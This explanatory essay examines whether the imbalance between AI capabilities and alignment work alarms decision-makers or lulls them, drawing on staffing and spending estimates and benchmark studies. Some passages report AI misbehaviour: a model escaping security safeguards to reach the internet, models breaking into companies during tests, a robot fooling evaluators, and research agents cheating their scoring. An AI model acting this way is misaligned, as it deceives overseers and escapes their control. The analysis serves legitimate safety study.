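# Capabilities work versus alignment work: does a high ratio alarm decision-makers or make them complacent?

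## What the ratio is and how it could change decisions

Companies that build artificial intelligence put most of their research effort into making their systems able to do more, and much less into making those systems do what their makers intend. Many researchers think this imbalance is dangerous in itself. A narrower dispute is about how it affects the people who decide whether to build and release a system. Some argue that it frightens them into caution, because they can see systems growing more powerful without comparable progress on safety. Others argue that the small amount of safety work, and the publicity around it, reassures them, so they release systems they would otherwise have held back. The dispute dates back to at least 2020, when Convergence Analysis, a research group, included both sides of it in a list of "crucial questions", asking whether clearer evidence of AI risk would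 make people behave better and what downside risks the work of reducing AI risk might carry.

### Capabilities work, alignment work and the ratio

Capabilities work is research, engineering and spending whose main effect is to make AI systems able to do more. Training a model to write better computer code is an example, and the results have been hard to miss. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, describes models that went in four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. (Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models.)

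Alignment work is technical work meant to make AI systems act as their developers intend, or to reveal when they do not. Examples include training a chatbot to refuse help with a biological weapon and testing whether it refuses. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, use nearly the same definition but also count funding for such work. They point out that one technique often improves both capabilities and alignment. For example, training a model on human ratings of its answers makes it better at summarising text and also makes it decline more harmful requests. This is why the definition includes the words "main effect", which leave room for argument about particular projects.

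The ratio is capabilities work divided by alignment work, measured in people, money, computing power or rate of progress. To model AI regulation, the economist Li Gan (2026) assumes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that a laboratory gives half of its computing power to capability research and 5 percent to safety research, which makes its compute ratio ten. The same laboratory could have a very different ratio if measured in staff, and published estimates for real companies use several units. Some writers also invert the ratio. Guest and colleagues, for example, recommend a high ratio of progress on safeguards to progress on capabilities.

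Decision-makers are those who can start, stop or limit the training and deployment of AI systems: company leaders, boards, regulators and legislators. One of them, Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company would not begin pre-training (the first and longest stage of training) its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Deployment here includes use inside the company and in tests, because a model can do damage before customers use it. For example, KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists 2026 incidents in which models from Google and Meta broke into outside companies during cybersecurity testing.

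The idea that the ratio matters more than speed goes back at least to the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström. In *Superintelligence odds and ends III* (2014), he explained why he had joined projects aimed at artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad human-like abilities, even though he thought a breakthrough to superintelligence would be terribly dangerous. He argued that the problem is "not so much the speed of progress towards AGI itself" as the ratio between that speed and the speed of progress on controlling such a system. He hoped that joining the field would raise the share of researchers who cared about control. He allowed that he might be deluding himself, and his two papers from this work contained nothing on control.

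A little algebra shows when he is right. Suppose AGI lies a distance *A* away and researchers approach it at speed *a*, while a solution to the control problem lies a distance *C* away and they approach it at speed *c*. Control comes first if *C*/*c* is smaller than *A*/*a*, or equivalently if the ratio *a*/*c* is smaller than *A*/*C*. Doubling both speeds doesn't change which comes first. Nobody knows *A* or *C*, so nobody can say how low the ratio needs to be.

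Decision-makers fit badly into this algebra. A parliament needs about as many months to pass a law whether the laboratories move fast or slowly, and Amodei's essay on policy compares political institutions to a tree creature from *The Lord of the Rings* that takes a whole day to say hello. Two worlds with the same ratio can therefore leave regulators with very different amounts of time. Häggström's claim is also about whether control arrives soon enough, and says little about how people react to the ratio while they wait. (The same post does set out, with evident unease, an argument that society prepares for a danger only once it sees a large research effort under way.)

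### How progress could alarm and how safety work could reassure

The alarm effect requires several steps in sequence. Capabilities work has to produce an ability that people outside the research team can see. Decision-makers have to notice it, notice that safety has not kept pace, and see the gap as dangerous. They then need the power and the will to act. Finally, their action has to reduce harm, whether by slowing training, narrowing a release or moving staff to safety work.

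Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, is close to a first-person account of this chain. He wrote in September that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, and that capabilities had to advance more slowly so that prevention "has time to keep up". The first of his two reasons was how fast AI had advanced since roughly that summer. It is still hard to show that the gap itself was the cause. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models that month, but its alarm was about an incident in which one of them got around security safeguards and reached the internet. According to Amodei, no specific incident prompted Anthropic's delay in November, but it came after many incidents elsewhere that summer and autumn, and some at Anthropic.

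The weakest step is probably the one from seeing a gap to seeing it as dangerous. An executive may see a powerful new model as a source of profit, and a general may see it as something the other side must not get first. Guest and colleagues note that arguments for AI being very risky usually include the claim that it could be very powerful, and that this can attract people to build it. The founders of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI all acted, to varying degrees, out of concern about large-scale AI risk, and their alarm led to more capabilities work.

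The complacency effect starts when alignment work, or just a claim about safety, makes a system look safer. For example, the system may refuse bad requests, pass tests or come with a long safety report. Decision-makers then lower their estimate of the danger, so they release the system, release it more widely, or drop a rule they had been drafting. Harm rises if deployment grows by more than the danger has shrunk.

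The distinction between perceived and actual safety is central here, because decision-makers can react only to how safe they believe a system to be, while the harm depends on how safe it is. Guest and colleagues retell a small case from robotics in which perceived and actual performance differed. Researchers were training a robot to grasp objects, with human evaluators judging its success through a camera. The robot moved its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it seemed to be holding the object. The evaluators became more confident in the robot even though its grip had not improved.

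Complacency can have quite different origins, and they call for different remedies:

- Real alignment work can produce it. A method may tame present models and fail on stronger ones, leaving people with a confidence that has gone out of date. Even a decision-maker who judges the safety of a system correctly may deploy it at a point where the developer gains and society loses, which Guest and colleagues call the dangerous valley.
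- Empty claims can produce it. Safetywashing, the practice of presenting work or a company as safer than it is, raises perceived safety and leaves actual safety where it was.
- Habituation can produce it with no safety work at all. Someone who has watched ten stronger models arrive without disaster may greet the eleventh with a shrug.

Habituation is awkward for the alarm view, because the stream of progress that should frighten people is also what gets them used to it.

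Put this way, the two effects are compatible, since both imply that people grow less careful as a system seems safer. The disagreement over a high ratio is about how much safety work it takes to reassure someone. If reassurance grows roughly in proportion to the work done, a little alignment work reassures only a little, and decision-makers facing a high ratio stay worried. The worst case is that a little work reassures them almost as much as a lot would, so they relax with hardly any protection in place.

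In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes safety progress (the ability to develop new levels of capability safely), risk evaluation (the ability to track and forecast the danger) and capability restraint (the ability to hold development back when necessary). Alignment work adds to safety progress. The worry about complacency is that it may also undermine risk evaluation and, as a result, capability restraint.

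### Deployment times chance of harm

A simple piece of accounting keeps the two effects comparable:

**expected harm = extent of deployment × chance of harm per unit deployed**

A unit of deployment can be one product, a million users or a year of use, as long as it stays the same throughout. Perceived safety affects how much decision-makers choose to deploy, while actual safety affects the chance of disaster per unit. Neither the amount nor the chance is fixed in advance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of builders and governments, and rejects the picture of AI as a dice throw with a set probability of disaster.

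All the numbers below are invented. They start from one unit of deployment with a 10 percent chance of harm.

| Case | Deployment | Chance of harm | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 10% | 0.10 |
| Alignment work halves the chance, deployment does not react | 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Alignment work halves the chance, deployment grows 1.5 times | 1.5 | 5% | 0.075 |
| Alignment work halves the chance, deployment triples | 3 | 5% | 0.15 |
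| Capability raises the chance, deployment does not react | 1 | 15% | 0.15 |
| Capability raises the chance, alarm halves deployment | 0.5 | 15% | 0.075 |

Complacency alone doesn't make alignment work backfire. If the work halves the chance of harm, deployment has to more than double before the world is worse off than at the start. If deployment grows to 1.5 times its original level, only half of the gain is lost. Similarly, if capabilities work raises the chance of harm from 10 to 15 percent, alarm has to cut deployment by more than a third to leave a net benefit. Whether the net effect is good or bad therefore depends on how strongly decision-makers react, and showing that they react in the expected direction is not enough to establish it.

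Two rows end at a harm of 0.075, but they are not equally good. The alignment route gives the world 1.5 units of whatever the AI system does and the other route gives 0.5, which is three times the use for the same harm. The formula leaves out this difference because it measures only harm.

Its most serious omission is time. Alarm may delay a system without reducing its eventual use, and safety researchers can use the delay. In his model of regulation, Gan treats safety knowledge as a stock, so what researchers learn now also protects later, stronger systems. In the scenario of his companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026), a year of safety research at a laboratory's usual rate cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been. With the invented numbers, a year's delay would cut the 15 percent chance to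 about 5.4 percent. Full deployment would then give an expected harm of 0.054, which is lower than the expected harm when alarm halves deployment. If reassurance instead brings the release forward by a year, the system is deployed without the benefit of that year's research.

However, Gan fitted the 36 percent to the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and he writes that nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides. If it provides none, the year is wasted. Informed people disagree widely on this. According to Gan, Amodei thinks slowing down could gain a year or two for alignment and testing, and that this would be worthwhile. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, holds that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

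The formula also treats every danger as a result of deployment. Gan separates the danger of each month a model spends in use from the danger of each step up in capability, when a laboratory trains a model whose properties nobody yet knows. Halving the number of users does not reduce the danger of the next training run. A pause in capability research removes that danger while the pause lasts, but does not change the models already in use.

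### Money and rivalry as the main drivers

Both effects may be small. A company may release a model because a competitor is about to release one, and a government may hold off regulating because it fears falling behind another country. How safe the model seems would then have little influence on either decision. The realistic rows in the table would be those in which deployment does not react, so alignment work would reduce harm by its full amount and no one could count on alarm to slow deployment.

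There is some support for this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international panel, warns that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to firms that put speed first, and that countries face a similar trade-off. In the essay that announced Anthropic's delay, Amodei called a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first. In the laboratory experiment *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in a simulated race chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead. They were members of the public playing a game, with the largest groups recruited from South Africa and Poland, so the result only suggests how executives might behave.

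In Gan's paper on racing, three competing laboratories take 18 months to get from automated coding to AI that surpasses top human scientists. Under a common rule on research, they would take 69 months. If racing at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, removing the commercial prize first closes over 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. The figure is 65 percent when Gan averages over the order in which the causes are removed. Extra safety research helps much less. If every laboratory had to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety, the risk in the race would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent, compared with 4.1 percent under the common rule.

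Gan calls these numbers illustrative, and they need particular care because he chose the strength of the contest to make his laboratories race at a speed he had assumed beforehand. The prize therefore has to account for whatever his other causes leave unexplained. He also assumes that the laboratories know exactly how dangerous their work is. Without a prize, they would keep slowing down as long as a month of delay cut cumulative hazard by more than 0.75 percent. At racing speed, a month of delay cuts it by 8.3 percent, so laboratories that took the danger for about an eleventh of its true size would race just as fast with no prize at all. An observer who saw only their speed could not tell whether it came from desire for the prize or complacency about the danger.

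Financial incentives do not always favour speed, either. Amodei wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on the announcement. One share price movement is weak evidence of what investors want, but it fits Anthropic's stated strategy of a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety as well as on products. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company running that race is also racing to superintelligence, and draws others into both races.

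## Measuring capabilities work against alignment work

There is no official figure for the ratio. The estimates come from a columnist, a wiki, a blogger and a few groups of researchers. They range from about 28:1 to about 150:1, and much of the spread comes from differences in what people counted.

### People

The newest headcount is in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, by the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026). According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, she counted roughly 373 people working full-time on safety among more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That is about 3.4 percent, or one safety worker to 28 others. Olson wrote that investment in safety roles looked like "a rounding error" beside the money going into more powerful systems.

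The 28 others presumably include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters, so there are fewer than 28 capabilities staff for each safety worker. The actual number depends on what counts as safety work, which the figure doesn't define. It adds a team of two or three at xAI to about 200 people at OpenAI without accounting for what each person does.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a blog post, gives a much narrower count, organisation by organisation. It covers teams working full-time on technical safety, including interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and counts about 600 full-time workers at 67 active organisations. Another 500 or so work on policy, governance and advocacy. The post lists 15 technical people at OpenAI, about a thirteenth of Olson's figure. The gap probably comes more from different definitions of who counts as a safety worker than from disagreement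 about who works at the company.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* bases its staff counts on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, combined with what its author called an intuitive guess. The author told critics on another forum that, for the non-technical groups, this meant guessing what fraction of the staff worked on AI safety at all. The technical count excludes people who spend only part of their time on safety. One commenter noticed that each revision had raised the figures for past years and estimated that the current figures might be too low by 50 to 100 percent.

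The ratio's trend matters as much as its level. The post estimates that technical safety staff grow by 21 percent a year, and another commenter put the growth of the capabilities field at 30 to 40 percent. At those rates, the ratio of capabilities to safety staff would rise by 7 to 16 percent a year. However, the 21 percent is probably too low, because the model inflates the early years by assuming that every organisation has had its present number of staff since its founding. For example, it counts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010.

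### Money and papers

Estimates in money are even less certain. The wiki page *Safety Spending at Scale* compares $700 million to $1.25 billion a year of safety spending with more than $100 billion for capabilities, a ratio of roughly 100:1 to 150:1, and warns that the figures depend heavily on the definition of safety spending. Counting only the 600 technical researchers, at an invented cost of $500,000 each, gives $300 million and a ratio above 330:1. Adding what companies spend on content filters, security staff and human raters would lower the ratio again. Capabilities spending is no easier to isolate, since the same data centres train new models, serve customers and run safety tests.

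In October 2023 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers made a nonbinding call for large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. If all the rest went to capabilities, the ratio of capabilities spending to safety spending would be at most two to one. Two and a half years later, Olson's figure of 3.4 percent of staff was about a tenth of that target, although a company's share of staff and its share of budget can differ considerably.

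When their paper appeared in *Science* in 2024, the same researchers put safety at 1 to 3 percent of AI publications, or 32 to 99 other papers for each safety paper. An advantage of counting papers is that anyone can repeat the count. But companies keep much of their capabilities research private, so the published ratio is lower than the real one. The safety label is also unreliable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) complain of "safety by association", where work by a safety team or a famous safety researcher passes as safety research whatever it contains. They add that researchers have a reason to describe ordinary work in terms of safety when they apply for grants.

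### Compute

Computing power might be the best unit, because it limits how many experiments researchers can run. But it is also the unit outsiders know least about, so modellers such as Gan have to assume what share goes to each kind of work.

OpenAI made the best-known promise in July 2023, when it pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured up to then, spread over four years, to a new team working on the alignment of superintelligent systems. The pledge didn't cover compute acquired later, so if the company's compute grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2 percent of the new total. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team that month. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been struggling for compute, and *Fortune* reported the same month that it had never received the promised share.

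### Work that belongs in both piles

All these counts require someone to sort work into capabilities and alignment, which can be hard. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one example. People compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. Alignment researchers helped develop the method to get models to do what people want.

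RLHF also proved commercially useful. In 2022 OpenAI researchers reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Later that year the company used the method to make ChatGPT. RLHF can be seen as alignment work, on the view that GPT-3 already had the abilities and RLHF only made it use them on request. Ren and colleagues also set out the case for seeing it as capabilities work. People prefer competent answers, so a developer who trains a model on their preferences is partly training it to be more competent. The chat models in their study were also not better than base models in every respect, since their calibration error (the gap between confidence and accuracy) was 11.5 percent higher on average.

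How much should such side effects count against alignment work? A rough estimate that circulates among alignment researchers multiplies three factors:

- the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers, say 1 to 10 percent;
- how much they speed up capabilities compared with what they would achieve by working on capabilities directly, say 10 percent;
- how many times worse it is to speed up capabilities by a month than it is good to speed up safety research by a month, say ten.

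The product is 1 to 10 percent, which is the share of safety work's value that side effects would cancel. The third factor is ten because the estimate treats safety research as a tenth of everything that makes the world readier for powerful AI, all of which loses a month. Defenders of the estimate put the loss lower, at about 1 percent, because they argue that capabilities research accounts for less than 30 percent of what brings powerful AI closer. Better chips, growing investment and commercial experience account for the rest. They also warn against avoiding every topic with a side effect. Ruling out 30 percent of possible safety projects, they argue, would lose more than 30 percent of the value, because the remaining projects would become crowded.

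On a pure exponential curve, jumping one year ahead brings each later milestone forward by exactly one year, so critics are wrong that a small early push on such a curve brings the dangerous level forward by much more. Two of their other points are stronger. Researchers at the frontier are few, so an idea that seems obvious to them might have taken others years to find. Small pushes also add up if every safety researcher dismisses their own as negligible. The estimate is also an average over many projects, most of which speed up nothing, so it can be correct for the field and still badly wrong for RLHF.

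### The "Safetywashing" benchmark study

Measuring the rate of progress seems to avoid the need to judge what anyone intended, because it depends only on results. But it requires a measure of alignment that does not simply go up with capability. Ren and colleagues tested in four steps whether the usual safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks with a score) meet this requirement.

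1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capabilities benchmarks, which covered matters such as school mathematics, medical examination questions and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark so that all twelve had the same mean and spread.
2. They looked for the weighted combination of the twelve on which the models differed most, which statisticians call the first principal component. It accounted for 70.8 percent of the variation. Each model's value on it became its capabilities score: 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B, for example, and −7.56 for a very small Qwen model.
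3. They took the same models' scores on safety benchmarks, reversed some so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation with the capabilities score. This compares two rankings. It is 100 percent if the models come in the same order, −100 percent if the order is reversed, and near zero if one ranking tells nothing about the other.
4. They repeated the comparison using the amount of compute that went into training each model, which they could estimate for 21 of the 26. The results were mostly similar.

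For scale, the capabilities benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average. Ren and colleagues call anything below 40 percent low. Some of their results for chat models:

| Benchmark | What a high score indicates | Correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts (used in research on supervising stronger models) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
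| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people tend to prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2% |
| Tree of Attacks with Pruning | Resistance to automated jailbreaks | −42.8% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Little power-seeking in text games | −46.1% |
| Sycophancy | Little echoing of the user's opinions | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Little knowledge of use for biological weapons | −87.5% |

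Ren and colleagues estimate that around half of the safety benchmarks largely track general capability. Small choices, such as which metric to use, can decide whether a benchmark does. For example, they compared two measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, with the models' accuracy on a test of general knowledge. Calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1 percent with accuracy, while the Brier score, a popular alternative, had a correlation of 95.5 percent. The Brier score is the squared calibration error plus a second term that shrinks as a model gets more answers right, so a more accurate model gets a better score even if its calibration is no better.

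An improvement is still real when the correlation is high. A model with a better TruthfulQA score does repeat fewer misconceptions. But its developer could have got the same improvement by training a larger model, so it should not count as progress in alignment work. The negative correlations are arguably more worrying, because larger models did worse on those benchmarks and capabilities work will not solve the problem by itself.

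The study compares different models, which limits what it can show about methods. A technique that raises one model's TruthfulQA score without changing its size or training data may still be real alignment work. Ren and colleagues also conclude that alignment theory is a "counterproductive paradigm" for guiding research, a much larger claim than their numbers support. Part of their evidence is a 62.1 percent correlation between capability and scores on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the answer they prefer. Someone worried about deceptive systems can accept that result and still argue that Chatbot Arena doesn't measure deception.

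### Later tests of the benchmarks

The main finding also held in a larger test. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, September 2026) reports results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks and uses 48 of those benchmarks in its main analysis. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capabilities benchmarks than with other benchmarks of their own kind. The pattern was similar for models from before and after October 2024.

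The two studies seem to disagree about bias, since Ren and colleagues found the bias benchmarks mostly independent of capability. Part of the reason may be how they used a test called BBQ. Ren and colleagues relied on its ambiguous questions, whose correlation with capability was −37.3 percent, and warned against its unambiguous ones, where the correlation was 76.8 percent. Desai and colleagues used the overall accuracy score and found that it behaves more like a reasoning test than a bias test. One BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report with a new commercial model.

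They also found two kinds of benchmark that capability does not explain: tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, and tests of whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other, so a developer can raise a refusal score by making the model refuse more requests of every kind. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Safety, or Just Capability?* It comes from R-Judge, where a model must pick out the unsafe records among transcripts of AI agents at work. A program that answers "unsafe" every time gets a headline score of 0.690, better than five of the 21 real models they tested.

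AI agents' benchmark scores can rise or fall with capability. In Wang and colleagues' data, models with more book knowledge were better at finishing customer-service tasks (a correlation of +0.60) but worse at refraining from blackmail or leaks in invented scenarios (−0.44), though the second correlation weakened in a larger set of models. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests models' inclination to use dangerous capabilities, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between general quality and safety. All these numbers deserve some suspicion because the samples are small. Wang and colleagues at first saw a strong trade-off between two safety benchmarks (−0.64) across seven models, but it vanished when they had 18. Ren and colleagues' sample was also small, at 26 models.

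*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compared benchmarks that had passed Ren and colleagues' test, which removes those that track capability. Results on the three jailbreak benchmarks agreed, but results on many of the others were almost unrelated. Alignment therefore has no single rate of progress, since a developer may do well on jailbreaks in a year when sycophancy gets worse. Anyone who quotes one rate has chosen, explicitly or not, how much weight to give each benchmark.

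### Automated alignment research

Comparing headcounts makes sense only as long as people do the work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested in August how much alignment work AI agents could take over. They studied ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each one, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about half an hour, received the model's scores on several safety benchmarks and tried again. The agents never saw the test questions, and the rules disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved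 the model's score on a benchmark the agents had not known about.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety supplied 30 ideas for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score and the human ideas closed 20 percent. Chen and colleagues rightly do not treat this as a fair contest. The humans could not see a result and revise their idea, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. The agents also cheated in 2.4 percent of 1,601 monitored runs, for instance by resubmitting the same method to get a better score, and Chen and colleagues discarded those runs.

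The low cost of agents makes headcounts an unreliable measure of alignment work. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and a human researcher cost $150. Running five agents for 48 hours therefore cost $960, not counting the hardware they train on. That is less than the cost of one researcher for a working day. A laboratory could do ten times as much of this kind of alignment work without hiring anybody, and neither the headcount ratio nor the spending ratio would show it.

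But capabilities researchers can use the same agents, so the real ratio may not fall. Which side gains more may depend on how quickly each can tell whether an idea has worked. The agents did well where a benchmark gave them a score within an hour, and capabilities work has many such benchmarks. Much of alignment work has none, especially supervising systems whose work people cannot check. The paper first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and accurately limits the claim to failures that researchers already know how to measure.

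### Faster progress, higher stakes

In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works on alignment, draws his impressions of the field as graphs without data. He is encouraged that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written rules. But he argues that the improvement "is not sufficient to match the higher stakes" of more capable systems. He says researchers have not fully solved dishonesty, reward hacking (earning a good score without doing what the user wanted) or models' vulnerability to deliberate attacks.

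He is somewhat reassured that models can now monitor other models, which works as long as they do not scheme or collude. He rejects the idea that researchers can now hand alignment over to AI, because companies will keep putting systems to riskier uses in the meantime. His optimism about direction needs the caveat from the benchmark studies that if models look better aligned as they become more capable, some of the improvement may simply be capability.

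An invented example shows how the ratio can get worse in one unit and better in another during the same year:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities spending | $50 billion | $100 billion |
| Alignment spending | $500 million | $800 million |
| **Ratio in money** | **100** | **125** |
| Points gained on a capabilities index | 10 | 12 |
| Points gained on safety tests that do not track capability | 4 | 8 |
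| **Ratio in rate of progress** | **2.5** | **1.5** |

Here capabilities researchers spend twice as much as the year before but gain only slightly more, while automated agents help alignment researchers double their gains. A newspaper could truthfully report a record imbalance while the company truthfully reported that safety was catching up. Only the direction of the last row is meaningful, because points on the two scales are not comparable. People could also be in more danger even as safety catches up, as Barak suggests. If the model fails half as often but companies have moved it from drafting emails to running payrolls, where a failure does ten times the damage, the expected damage has risen fivefold.

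### Which unit decision-makers can see

Company leaders can look up their own staff, budgets and compute, although someone still has to sort the work into capabilities and alignment. They know much less about their rivals. Regulators and legislators mostly rely on what companies and journalists publish. Investment in capabilities makes headlines, but no equally authoritative figure for safety budgets is reported with it. These officials may also come across a headcount such as Olson's, and she wrote that the staffing "should cause some alarm".

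Decision-makers probably see rate of progress more often than the other measures, because developers usually release a new model with a table of scores. As long as many safety benchmarks correlate with capability, a larger model will appear to improve in both safety and capability, and a legislator who judges by those scores will underestimate the ratio. A legislator who judges by headcounts may overestimate it as AI agents take over more of the alignment work.

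## The argument that visible AI progress makes decision-makers cautious

If decision-makers judge AI by what they see it do, faster capabilities work might frighten them sooner and give them longer to prepare. Some people who consider AI very dangerous have therefore asked whether capabilities work can reduce the danger. The best-known argument of this kind comes from Eric Drexler, an engineer famous for his work on nanotechnology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom borrowed it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and that year Häggström considered using it to defend his own AGI research.

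### The Drexler–Bostrom argument

As *Superintelligence odds and ends III* sets it out, the argument applies to any dangerous technology X:

1. The risks of X are great.
2. Reducing them will take a period of serious preparation.
3. Serious preparation will begin only once large parts of society take the prospect of X seriously.
4. They will take it seriously only once a large research effort to develop X is under way.
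5. The earlier that effort starts, the longer it will take, because it starts from less advanced supporting technology.
6. So an earlier start means a longer period of serious preparation and a greater reduction in risk.
7. So a serious research effort should start immediately.

Bostrom was interested in how a reason to go slowly could become a reason to hurry. An argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, sets these steps against the simpler argument that people should develop superintelligence more slowly because it is dangerous. The map also includes a premise left unstated in the list above, that more time to prepare is better.

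The argument has a logical gap in the middle. Steps 3 and 4 both contain the words "only once", so a research effort is necessary for preparation but not sufficient. Society could watch a large effort for thirty years and do nothing without contradicting either step, but step 6 holds only if preparation follows soon after the effort begins. A commenter on Häggström's post gave the example of climate change, where people know of some awful consequences, have glimpsed others, and still do little to prevent them.

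Step 4 is also too strong. In a 2015 comment under *Superintelligence 27*, a member of a reading group on Bostrom's book wrote that awareness of AI risk had made a huge leap that year. They credited an open letter, Elon Musk's donation to a safety organisation and a series of popular articles, none of which was an attempt to build AGI. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that JD Vance, the US vice president, had read *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project. Writing can evidently reach people in power, but *AI 2027* appeared when AI companies were already enormous, and Vance might have ignored it in 2010. The weaker claim that a large effort makes the prospect much easier to believe seems right.

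An early start helps only if step 5 is true. Suppose that starting a year earlier makes the effort take *k* years longer. The technology then arrives 1 − *k* years sooner, and society can see the effort for *k* more years before it does. If *k* is 0.5, the technology arrives half a year sooner, and society has an extra half a year in which it could prepare. If *k* is zero, the technology arrives a year sooner and nobody gains any time to prepare. An early effort can also reduce *k* by speeding up the technology it depends on, for instance by creating demand for better chips.

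Even if *k* is large, the argument's conclusion doesn't follow. If X were a bomb that could destroy the planet, the first six steps would be about as plausible as before, but the sensible policy would be never to start. Drexler's reasoning compares an early start with a late one, so it needs the further premise that somebody will eventually build the technology.

### The steps now that the effort is huge

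Nobody can choose an early start any more, so steps 5 to 7 can no longer guide a decision. Step 4 also matters little now, because whatever scale of research society had to see before it took AI seriously is already visible. According to Amodei, models have made gains in biology, physics and mathematics similar to those in writing code. If decision-makers are still unprepared, it can't be because nobody is trying to build the technology.

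Steps 1 to 3 still apply, but they now favour a slower pace. Once the effort is visible, people who take it seriously can use any extra year before superintelligence to prepare. The AI Futures Project used this reasoning in July 2026, when it proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the proposal's six authors, told Axios that a delay "gives society more time to prepare".

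In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Kokotajlo also explained how governments might arrange the delay. A US president would decide in 2028 or 2029 to slow down by agreement with China, and the policy's first principle would be to buy time. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He expects an American slowdown to slow China too, since Chinese progress largely builds on American progress. The plan presumably depends on the alarm effect, because a president would need to see great danger before wanting such an agreement. But Kokotajlo doesn't propose speeding up research to produce that alarm.

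The remaining question in the original argument is whether small additions to the existing effort, by slightly speeding up progress today, would leave people better prepared when AI becomes dangerous.

### Capability overhang

One reason to think visible progress makes decision-makers cautious is capability overhang, meaning abilities that existing models and hardware could already yield but that nobody has yet drawn out. People underestimate AI while an overhang lasts. When somebody draws the abilities out, the change is abrupt and leaves little time to react. It may be safer to draw them out early, so that people have an accurate picture of what AI can do.

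Bostrom discussed a hardware version of this argument. *Superintelligence 27* summarises him as arguing that if plenty of computing power is already available when someone discovers how to build machine intelligence, intelligence will then grow faster. People would have less opportunity to respond or to limit how much hardware an AI could reach. Small projects, which are less likely to care about safety, would be better able to compete. Bostrom concluded that faster hardware progress was probably bad. Better software uses up idle hardware and better chips add to it, so the overhang argument supports only some kinds of capabilities work.

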